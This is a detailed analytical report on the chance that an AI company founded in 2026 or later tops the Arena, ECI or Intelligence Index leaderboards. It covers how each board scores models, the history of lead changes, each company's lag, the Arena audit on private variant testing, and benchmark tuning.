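# Could an AI company founded after 2025 reach the top of the frontier leaderboards?

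## What the question asks

Large language models are AI programs that learn from huge collections of text and can then write, reason and carry out tasks on a computer. Since 2023 several organisations have published rankings of them, known as leaderboards. Frontier leaderboards rank the most capable general-purpose models. The three main ones are Arena, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The question is how likely a company founded in 2026 or later is to take first place on them.

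In this report, an entrant is a newly founded company that trains, or plans to train, its own general-purpose models. An incumbent is a company that already has models at or near first place when the entrant starts. First place can pass from one incumbent to another or to an entrant. Frequent changes at the top are therefore weak evidence that entrants can win, because the same few incumbents could be overtaking one another.

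### How the three leaderboards score models

Arena uses people's votes. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, described the procedure when they launched the site: a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer. Only then does the site reveal the models' names. The votes feed a rating of the kind that chess players have. If model i has rating Ri and model j has rating Rj, the chance that i beats j is

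P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

With equal ratings, the exponent is zero and each model has a 50% chance of winning. A 400-point lead raises the higher-rated model's chance to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. Leads at the top are far smaller. For a 14-point lead, 10^(−14/400) is about 0.923 and 1/1.923 is about 0.52, so the higher-rated model wins about 52 of every 100 votes. The predictions depend only on the gap between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model would not change them.

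At first the site adjusted ratings after each vote, raising a model that did better than the formula predicted and lowering one that did worse. It now uses a Bradley–Terry fit, which keeps the same curve but finds the ratings that best explain all the votes at once. This also lets the company correct for voters' habits. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into two-model contests. The model on the left had an advantage in those contests, as did any model from the developer whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the fit for each bias.

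The ECI has no voters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, builds it from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. Developers test their models on different benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being useful once every good model scores near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, offers a way to stitch such scattered results together. Each model gets one number for capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for how sharply scores rise as capability rises. The link between them is a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

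expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.2, a model at 155 should score 73%, one at 165 should score 95%, and one at 175 just over 99%. Going from 150 to 155 adds 23 percentage points to the score, while going from 165 to 175 adds four. Epoch therefore learns little from a nearly solved benchmark about which of two strong models is better.

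The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. It scores only models with at least four benchmark results. New data can change old scores. Epoch AI listed GPT-5.2 at 153.75 in a table from earlier in 2026, and at 155 on its *GPT-5.2* page by late November.

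The Intelligence Index, the simplest of the three, is a weighted average of test results. The firm Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, under the same conditions for every model. The current version combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge). The heaviest tests count for 15% each, so a model that gains ten points on one of them gains 1.5 points overall, which can be enough to change the ranking.

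The firm also replaces the tests from time to time. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced an overhaul that added two tests, upgraded three and dropped three. For the first time, most of the index (60%) rested on private questions or withheld answers. Scores from different versions are not comparable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 53 points under September's version and 57 under October's.

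### Who is at the top

Going into December 2026, the three leaderboards do not agree on a leader.

| Leaderboard | Date | First place | Next company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (text) | 22 November 2026 | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) | Meta, Muse Wonder (1,512) |
| Intelligence Index | 17 November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (62) |
| ECI | September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (166) | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (164) |

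The best score on the ECI had risen to 173 by late November. Of the four companies in the table, Google was founded in 1998, Meta in 2004 (as Facebook), OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic, the youngest, in 2021.

The leaderboards disagree widely. On the text board of Arena (2026), which by then held 9.2 million votes on 427 models, OpenAI had no model in the top fifteen, although GPT-6 Astra had been listed since September. Claude Fable 5.2 was 25 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. That same week, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported Fable 5.2 first on that index, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Carbon third. Arena measures which answers visitors prefer, while the Intelligence Index measures performance on difficult tasks, so an entrant that reached first place on one might rank far lower on the other.

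### How the wording changes the answer

"The top" could mean first place or the top five, and "top five" could mean five models or five companies. On Arena in November, the first five models came from three companies because Google held the first three places. The top five is much easier to reach if it counts companies. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the leading developers on its index as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and Moonshot, in that order. SpaceXAI, which began as xAI, and the Chinese company Moonshot both date from 2023, so two companies about three years old were in the top five by that count, though neither was first.

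A narrow ranking is easier to win than an overall one, if only because there are so many of them. GPT-6 Astra led the overall ECI in September and set a record on its mathematics version, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. Arena runs separate boards for web development, search, documents, image editing, video and more. Between June and October 2026 it added three others, for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), for building complete web applications, and for how reliably agents behave. Small specialist firms such as Ideogram and Recraft compete on the image boards without building a general-purpose model. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also compete among themselves. The best of these in Artificial Analysis' October results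 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 12 points behind the overall leader and whose weights had not yet been released. If first place on any board counts, a new company has dozens of chances, and the number keeps growing. The question is much harder, and more interesting, when it is about the overall rankings.

First place can be shared, and it can change when scores are recalculated. In early September Claude Fable 5.1 led the Intelligence Index alone. Later that month Artificial Analysis changed some of the tests, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place at 53. In June ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the ECI from GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 to 160. A later Epoch AI table put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.29 to 161.00, and by mid-September Epoch AI's *Models* listing had Fable 5 ahead again, by 163 to 162. The uncertainty ranges in the table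 ran from about 158 to about 170 for both models, so the data could not clearly separate them. A new company could also reach first place by a fraction of a point and lose it at the next recalculation. Someone settling a bet on the question would need to know whether a shared lead counts and which day's ranking to use.

The answer also depends on how long a company must lead. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. A rule that one model must stay first for six months would therefore have excluded every leader after GPT-4. A company can stay first for longer by replacing its own model with a better one, but an entrant would then have to build a leading model twice. Requiring only a single day in first place would set a low bar for a company that is already close. Any probability also needs an end date, because the chance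 of reaching the top by the end of 2027 is very different from the chance of ever reaching it.

The next choice is whether the company must have trained the model itself, because a small team can outrank a model's maker by giving that model further training. In the first table that Zheng and colleagues published, in May 2023, first place went to Vicuna-13B, which the site's organisers, a small team, had made at modest cost by further training Meta's LLaMA. LLaMA-13B came eighth of nine, 237 points lower, which by the formula above means that Vicuna would win about 80% of votes against it. The table was not a frontier leaderboard, because it left out the strongest commercial models of the day.

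A company can now do something similar by building on an open-weight model or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can also write software that directs another company's model through a task, without training anything. Arena's code board already lists some models together with the software that runs them. A newcomer that topped a board with a system built around Claude or GPT would have shown engineering skill, but it would still depend on an incumbent, which could raise the model's price or build the same product. This report counts a company as an entrant only if it trains its own model.

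"Founded after 2025" should also be read strictly, as founded on or after 1 January 2026. This excludes several young companies that are often thought of as new challengers, including Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI (both founded in 2024) and Thinking Machines Lab (February 2025). At the start of December 2026, the oldest company that qualifies is eleven months old. A company that started in late 2025 but announced itself in 2026 does not qualify. Existing businesses with new names, such as SpaceXAI, should not count either, nor should a laboratory that an incumbent spins off with its models and staff.

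The chance that at least one new company succeeds can be much higher than the chance that a particular one does. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 entrants each have a 1% chance. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. But their outcomes are probably linked. For example, all 30 would fail if latecomers could not get enough computing power. If they all succeed or all fail together, the chance that any succeeds is 1%. If one company's success ruled out all the others, the chance would be 30%. So someone can reasonably expect each new company to fail and still think it quite possible that one will succeed.

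### Base rates and reference classes

One way to estimate the probability of an event like this is to look at how often similar events have happened. The base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which the event occurred, and the reference class is the set of cases chosen as comparable. Suppose you want to know whether tomorrow's train will be late. It was late on 12 of the last 60 working days, so the base rate is 20%. But snow is forecast, and the train was late on four of the five snowy days among those 60, which gives a base rate of 80%. Both figures are correct. The snowy days resemble tomorrow more closely, but there are only five of them, so a different outcome on one day would have changed the base rate by 20 percentage points.

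The same trade-off is worse for AI companies. A reference class of all AI start-ups would be large, but most of them never tried to train a frontier model, so including them would push the base rate misleadingly close to zero. Restricting the class to companies that raised a great deal of money and trained their own general-purpose models makes the comparison fairer but leaves very few cases. Anyone who lists those companies from memory will remember the ones that succeeded and forget those that closed or changed business, which makes the base rate too high. The same test of success also has to apply to past and future companies. If a three-way tie or one day in first place counts for the older companies, it has to count for a company founded in 2026.

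## How often the lead changes, and between whom

A base rate for newcomers requires a list of who has been first and for how long. The ECI is the easiest source because Epoch AI publishes each model's score and release date. In July 2026, Epoch AI went through the models in order of release, identified each one that outscored all earlier models, and counted the days until a later model beat it.

GPT-4 held the lead for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The next longest leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for its o1-mini and 84 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI counted 17 leaders after GPT-4, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

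These leads are reconstructions, because the paper behind the index appeared in 2025 and GPT-4 had no published ECI score during its year in the lead. The count begins with GPT-4 because the public index has no scores for models released before 2023. One of those earlier models may have led for longer than GPT-4, though Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely.

### The leaders by company

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news report on the analysis, reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, though OpenAI was often replacing its own model. The table below applies the same rule to later scores, which Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, and groups consecutive leaders from the same company. It dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25 March 2025, as the July analysis did. The entries for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra come from the September scores given earlier.

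| First day in front | Company | Leading models, in order | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| 25 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
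| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 | about 90 |
| Early September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | not known |

Eighteen models held first place in turn from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Nine of the 17 changes moved the lead to a different company, and in the other eight one OpenAI model replaced another. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra brought the totals by September 2026 to 19 changes of model and ten changes of company, all among the same three companies.

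OpenAI led for 1,014 of the 1,183 days between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, or 86%. Anthropic led for 124 days and Google for 45. GPT-4's long run explains only part of this, since OpenAI still led for 80% of the days after it ended. After GPT-4 lost the lead, the median time in first place was 48 days for a model and 78 days for a company, so the lead passed between companies less often than between models.

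### How much the list depends on the scoring

Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change, however small, but does not count a tie. In its July scores, xAI's Grok 4 tied OpenAI's o3 at 147.10, but this does not affect the list because OpenAI had released the slightly stronger o3-pro a month before Grok 4. In the September scores, Grok 4 was 0.6 points behind o3-pro, the closest any fourth company had come to leading the ECI by then.

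Some of the lead changes had margins just as small. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year in first place by 0.3 points, well within the uncertainty of both scores. If a new leader had to win by at least one point, the leading model would have changed 13 times up to Fable 5 instead of 17, and the leading company six times instead of nine. Anthropic would lose two of its three periods in first place, and OpenAI would have led without a break from March 2023 to June 2024.

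The scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index. An earlier table, covering models up to December 2025, had Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 and GPT-5.2 at 152.03, so Google would have ended the year in front. The later tables reverse that order and add GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored higher than both, so Google's time in the lead shrank to 23 days. The earlier table also listed Gemini 1.5 Pro only once, with a May 2024 date and a score of 132.32. That entry would have put Google in front for the whole summer of 2024 and removed Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the list of leaders. The later tables split it into a May version, which scored about 127, and a September version, which scored almost 133 but came out when o1-mini was already ahead.

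Both the July count and the September scores put the total at 17, but only by coincidence. Epoch AI reached 17 in July, when GPT-5.5 Pro still led. The September scores give 16 successors to GPT-4 up to that point, and Fable 5 is the seventeenth. Because one refit can change the count, a forecast should not rely on it.

A refit also makes it hard to extend the list past September. The scale's two fixed points have not changed, but scores above 150 appear to have spread further apart. GPT-5.2 was 3.3 points above GPT-5 in the September data and about five points above it by late November. If higher scores spread in proportion, GPT-6 Astra's 166 would now be somewhere in the low 170s. The record of 173 in late November therefore doesn't prove that another model has overtaken it, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. Comparing two versions of Epoch AI's explanation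 of the index also reveals one rule change, which affects only the specialised scores, such as the one for mathematics. Epoch AI used to require results on two benchmarks in the field, and now also requires the model to score between 5% and 95% on them.

### First place on Arena

Arena has a longer public history than the ECI. It has released a dataset of every leaderboard it has published, and its text leaderboard goes back to May 2023. Since then, the average score of the top five models has risen from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500. The standings below are snapshots, so they give only a minimum number of lead changes and cannot be used to calculate a median.

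GPT-4 was first in mid-2023, once the site had added the main commercial models. In the spring of 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1,440 points, according to a copy of the board on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. By 12 June, according to Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, Google had the top two places, and its best model had 1,478 points. OpenAI's best model was 53 points lower, a wide gap for the top of this board. By Arena's formula, Google's model would win about 58 of every 100 votes against OpenAI's.

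The shortest lead in these standings came in November 2025. Arena added xAI's Grok 4.1 to the text board on 17 November and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th. Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* (2026), a rather dramatised account, gives Grok 4.1 a record score of 1,483 and Gemini 3 Pro 1,501, and by that account xAI led for less than a day. The dates, at least, match Arena's log. xAI counts as a leader that month under a rule that accepts a single day, but under almost no stricter rule.

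Anthropic then led for a long time. In March its Claude Opus 4.6 models "remained on top", according to Arena's *March 2026* (2026), while Google's newest model was third and OpenAI's was sixth. In June, Mikhail Doroshenko's leaderboard newsletter recorded Claude Fable 5 overtaking Opus 4.6 for first place, by 1,510 to 1,504. Some time after mid-August, Arena had the two at 1,506 and 1,505, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 at 1,500 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1,493. By 22 November, Google had retaken the lead with Gemini 4 Carbon.

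Four companies have led these standings: OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. First place moved between companies at least five times, and probably more, since the first two dates are almost two years apart. Claude Opus 4.6 was first on Arena in March and seems to have stayed there until June, but it never led the ECI, where OpenAI was in front for that whole period. So OpenAI's 86% share of the days is partly a result of what the ECI measures, and its share of 2026 would be much smaller on Arena.

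Doroshenko's June issue lists 12 leaderboards with new leaders. Claude Fable 5 had taken at least eight of them, including Arena's text and code boards, a software engineering benchmark and several for visual design. Because a strong general model tends to win many boards at once, a newcomer trying to win any one of several dozen boards has fewer separate chances than the number of boards suggests.

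### How many months each company is behind

First place leaves out how close everyone else is. Because the ECI rises fairly steadily, a gap in points can be turned into time. Epoch AI found that the record has gone up by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For models without that ability the rate was about six points a year. Fourteen points a year is about 1.17 a month, so a company seven points behind the leader is six months behind. (At 15 points a year, another common estimate, it would be 5.6 months.)

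Epoch AI noted that when the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time.

The next table measures each company's best model in mid-August 2026 against Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time.

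| Company | Best model | ECI | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
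| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9.0 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 10.6 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 17.1 |

Six companies were between four and six and a half months behind the front, and about two points separated them. They were further from the front than from each other. Companies that release open weights may be further behind than this, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that they tune their models more heavily to the benchmarks.

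A company's lag on a single date can be misleadingly small or large, because it grows by a month every month until the company releases a better model. Through August 2026, OpenAI's largest gap was 2.8 points, or about 2.4 months, in the weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic was seven months behind in February 2025, just before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek's R1 came within about two and a half months of the leader in January 2025, but by the time DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, the company was 13 months behind.

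xAI's lag swung just as widely. Grok 4 was only half a month behind when it came out in July 2025, and by the following February xAI's best scored model was eight months behind. The September data have no score for Grok 4.1, the model that led Arena for a day, so the true gap was probably smaller. But xAI was about nine months behind again in early July 2026, before Grok 4.5 and 4.6 narrowed the gap. A company can get near the front with one good model and be far from it within a year.

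Meta shortened its lag the fastest. At the start of April 2026, its best scored model was still Llama 4 Maverick, at 133, a level the record had passed 19 months earlier, in September 2024. Then Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 152.6, a level the record had passed less than five months before. This shows that a company with Meta's money and staff can recover from a long lag, but it is much weaker evidence about a company with neither.

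The order has changed since August. In September GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which put Anthropic a little under two months behind. In November Google and Meta were the top two companies on Arena, although both had been well back in the August table. Arena measures different things from that table, but both companies had also released new models since then.

### Rivalry and entry

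Leads have become shorter since GPT-4, which The Decoder took as a sign that competition has become much fiercer. Competition is part of the reason, since Anthropic and Google have both shown that they can beat OpenAI. But leads would have shortened even without new competition, because companies release models more often and the record now rises more than twice as fast as it did for models without reasoning, so any fixed score is out of date sooner. OpenAI used four models to hold first place for 180 days from December 2025, so the top model changed often during one of the longest stays by any company on the list.

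For assessing the chances of a company founded in 2026, how often a company takes the lead for the first time is more useful than how often the lead changes. On the ECI, this has happened twice since GPT-4, with Anthropic in February 2024 and Google in March 2025. The next 12 changes of leading model, up to GPT-6 Astra, were all from companies that had led before. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all existed before GPT-4 came out, and Google was already well established. xAI, founded in 2023, has also led on Arena, and is the only company on either list younger than Anthropic.

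A forecast based only on how often the lead changes could overstate a newcomer's chances. If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, there will be about eight changes by the end of 2027, but the same three or four companies could account for all of them, as they have for the last 12 on the ECI.

The lead changes give some evidence about newcomers, but only about the last step, which is passing the leader after building a model within a few points of the best one. Between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, the record rose by an average of 2.1 points per change, which is less than two months of progress at the current rate. A company within two points of the record could therefore take the lead with its next good release, and no incumbent has been able to prevent that for long. But being close doesn't guarantee the lead. Anthropic had some of the best models in the world throughout 2025, yet it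 didn't lead the ECI for almost 21 months, from September 2024 to June 2026. Google led for 45 days in more than three years.

The first step looks much harder, because the top score keeps rising. Epoch AI's trend, extended to 1 January 2027, reaches about 170 on September's scale, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for the next record-holder. In mid-August the best model from any company that had never led the ECI was Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 157. A company founded in January 2026 that released its first model a year later would have to beat that score by about 13 points, and each month of delay would add more than a point.

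## What first place on a leaderboard does and does not show

The margins at the top are so small that a company can take first place by luck or by training its model for the ranking. A newcomer could therefore come first without having the best model. It could also come first because the companies with the best models have not released them.

### The audit of Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest audit of Arena. It combines data from about two million battles (Arena's two-model contests) with leaderboard records of 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena. They disclose this, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than rivals' models.

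Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. "The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, counts these models using 5,864 battles collected between January and March 2025, in which researchers asked the models who had trained them. Meta had 27 private models on the main board and 16 more on the board for image interpretation. Google had ten, Amazon had seven, and xAI and the start-up Reka had one each. The researchers found none from universities. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it, and Meta's may be unusually high because the three months included its preparations for Llama 4.

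Meta did not have to publish the results for all 27 of its variants. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, it released one model, which entered the leaderboard in second place. Arena later said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version to suit human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena also said it would add the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

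Singh and colleagues suspect that private testing also explains some quick changes in first place. Google took the lead on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and Google regained it with a different model on the 21st. No company develops a new frontier model in a week, so Google had probably been testing several at once. Such changes are weak evidence of whose research is ahead.

Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. At their daily peaks, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in 34% of the battles the team sampled, compared with 22% for xAI's most-shown model and 3.3% for Reka's. The daily samples were small (OpenAI's peak was 34 of 100 battles, just after GPT-4.5 came out). But over the whole period, Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The data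 are useful to developers because they show what visitors ask, and 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

Arena had almost stopped showing visitors 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's rating is based on old contests, so it can become inaccurate if visitors start asking different questions. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one of them halfway through changed the ranks of all four.

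The team then measured how much a developer could gain from private testing. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. In both cases, a developer allowed to publish only the better score would have ranked higher.

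The team also tested the value of the data by training three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training material came from Arena. Each copy competed against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of contests, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra wins did not come from a general improvement.

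### Arena's reply

Arena disputed much of this. It said its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine for Cohere in 2025, at least twice as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The identical copies had overlapping error margins, so the 17-point difference was noise. ArenaHard is a separate test from Arena, with a fixed set of questions and no human voters.

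LMSYS (2024), which ran the site at the time, had indeed published a policy that March. But Arena promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old one did not. The point about noise is correct but doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The objection to ArenaHard is stronger. ArenaHard results correlate closely with Arena's across many models, but that doesn't guarantee that training on Arena data would raise a particular model's Arena score as much as its ArenaHard score.

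The biggest disagreement was about the size of the gain. The audit gives two inconsistent simulated figures, about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve, and that the width the audit team chose for the curve determined the size of the gain. Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

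### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose a company submits ten equally strong variants of a model and publishes the one with the highest score. Each score is based on a sample of votes, so it differs from the variant's true score by a random error. If these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (about two-thirds of the scores land within 10 points of the truth), the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 15 points, too high. That is as large as Google's lead over Meta in November.

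| Variants tested | Expected excess, if scores vary by 10 points | Expected excess, if scores vary by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

The last column agrees with Arena's figure for 50 variants and with *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which took Meta's 27 variants as its main case and projected a gain of about 10 points at 3,464 votes per model. The gain is larger with fewer votes. Under Arena's rating formula, the rating of a model with 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and 1,000 votes can now be enough for a model to be listed.

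The audit's larger figures partly reflect real differences in strength among its simulated variants. Arena sees nothing wrong with picking a variant that is really better, because helping developers find their best model is part of a leaderboard's job. That is fair, but the variant voters like best may not be the most capable.

The effect of luck also shrinks as a model collects more votes. If its first 1,000 votes overstated its score by 15 points and the next 3,000 were unbiased, its combined score would be only about four points too high. A lucky variant could take first place at launch but would probably soon lose it to a better model.

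Outsiders can rarely tell how much selection has taken place. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) calculated how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a leaderboard claim no longer held up. On an archived board of 4,576 models, one contested claim held up if the developer had tried five variants but not if it had tried twenty. Nobody could check which number was closer to the truth without a complete log of private tests.

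### What Arena has changed, and who benefits

Arena has since adopted some of the audit's recommendations. It began a public list of retired models in June 2025, under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* made a model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. In September 2025 Arena extended this rule to every model with earlier anonymous tests, but didn't specify a number of votes. It also began removing votes from users with abnormal voting patterns. A developer that wants a score listed at launch must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, which addresses the confusion over Llama 4.

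Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants, perhaps at three, but Arena has done neither. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately. The April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also allowed Arena to show new and leading models more often. Arena reweights the votes so that this does not bias the scores, but those models' developers still receive more data.

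These practices favour incumbents. A large company usually has many variants to choose from and collects data through several popular models, while a young company may have one finished model. But the advantage is too small to keep out a strong newcomer. The audit found only one private xAI model in early 2025, yet xAI's Grok 3 reached the top of Arena that March, on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

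A ten-point gain from luck can put a company in first place only if it is already within about ten points of the lead. A newcomer that gets that close has the same right to test variants, and could use it to reach first place without spending much. It could also train its model to suit Arena's voters. LMSYS (2024) introduced an adjustment for answer length, headings, bold type and lists, to separate style from substance, but a developer can still train for other things voters like.

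### Error margins at the top

The ECI also has error margins, because it estimates a model's capability from a limited set of benchmark results. In the mid-2026 table that OpenAI narrowly led, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.29 (interval 158.43 to 170.30) and Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.00 (interval 158.16 to 169.22). The intervals are about 40 times as wide as the gap between the scores. If the two errors were independent and roughly bell-shaped, the chance that GPT-5.5 Pro was really the stronger model would be 52% or 53%.

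Both intervals are lopsided. GPT-5.5 Pro's extends nine points above its score and less than three below. This is probably because the best models have nearly solved many of the benchmarks.

Many other models' intervals overlap with the leader's. Even GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.72 with an upper limit of 159.70. GLM-5.2 still isn't a serious candidate for the best model, because its true value would have to be near the top of its range while GPT-5.5 Pro's was near the bottom. The errors are probably linked too, because the intervals of all the strong models stretch upwards, so new and harder benchmarks might raise their scores together. A lead of eight or nine points is good evidence that a model is better, but a lead of 0.3 points is almost no evidence.

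Arena now shows this uncertainty by giving each model a range of possible ranks alongside its place in the list. Suppose the leader has 1,510 points and the runner-up 1,504, each with a margin of five. The leader's true score could be as low as 1,505 and the runner-up's as high as 1,509, so the runner-up's range of ranks includes first place and Arena counts the two as tied. A newcomer could therefore share first place while listed third or fourth.

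When models are this close, very few votes can decide the order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a handful of votes could change the top ranks on Arena, and that rankings on other voting sites were similarly fragile. It also cites earlier work in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, were enough to change the top ranks.

### Tuning to benchmarks

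Developers can tune their models to benchmarks as well as to voters. Many benchmarks are public, so a company can train on similar questions, keep whichever version scores best, and neglect skills that no benchmark covers. Its scores then rise more than its model's general ability does. Epoch AI acknowledges that it overestimates some models as a result, perhaps open-weight ones most of all.

Developers may report only their best results, so Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects other results from independent leaderboards. This helps against selective reporting but not against tuning, since a model tuned to a test scores high whoever runs the test. Most of the Intelligence Index now relies on private questions, which are a better defence against tuning, though a company can still train its model on the same kinds of task.

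The warning matters here because some of the young companies closest to the front, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, release open weights. If tuning had added three points to the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model's true gap to the leader in August 2026 would have been about seven months, not 4.4. The three points are hypothetical, but an error of that size would make catching up look much easier than it is.

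### Models that companies do not release

Arena ranks only models that the public can use, though companies can test unreleased models there anonymously. Epoch AI's table includes an unreleased Google system for mathematics, but without an ECI score.

For at least part of summer 2026, the model in first place was probably not the strongest in existence. Claude Fable 5 led the ECI in mid-August, while OpenAI was delaying GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI then decided to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Astra took first place in September.

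Anthropic was also holding back a model, "Model 2", which seemed to be stronger than its top model, Mythos 5. It used Model 2 heavily for its own coding and data generation and had no plans to release it. Not every unreleased model is stronger than the released ones, though. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to release.

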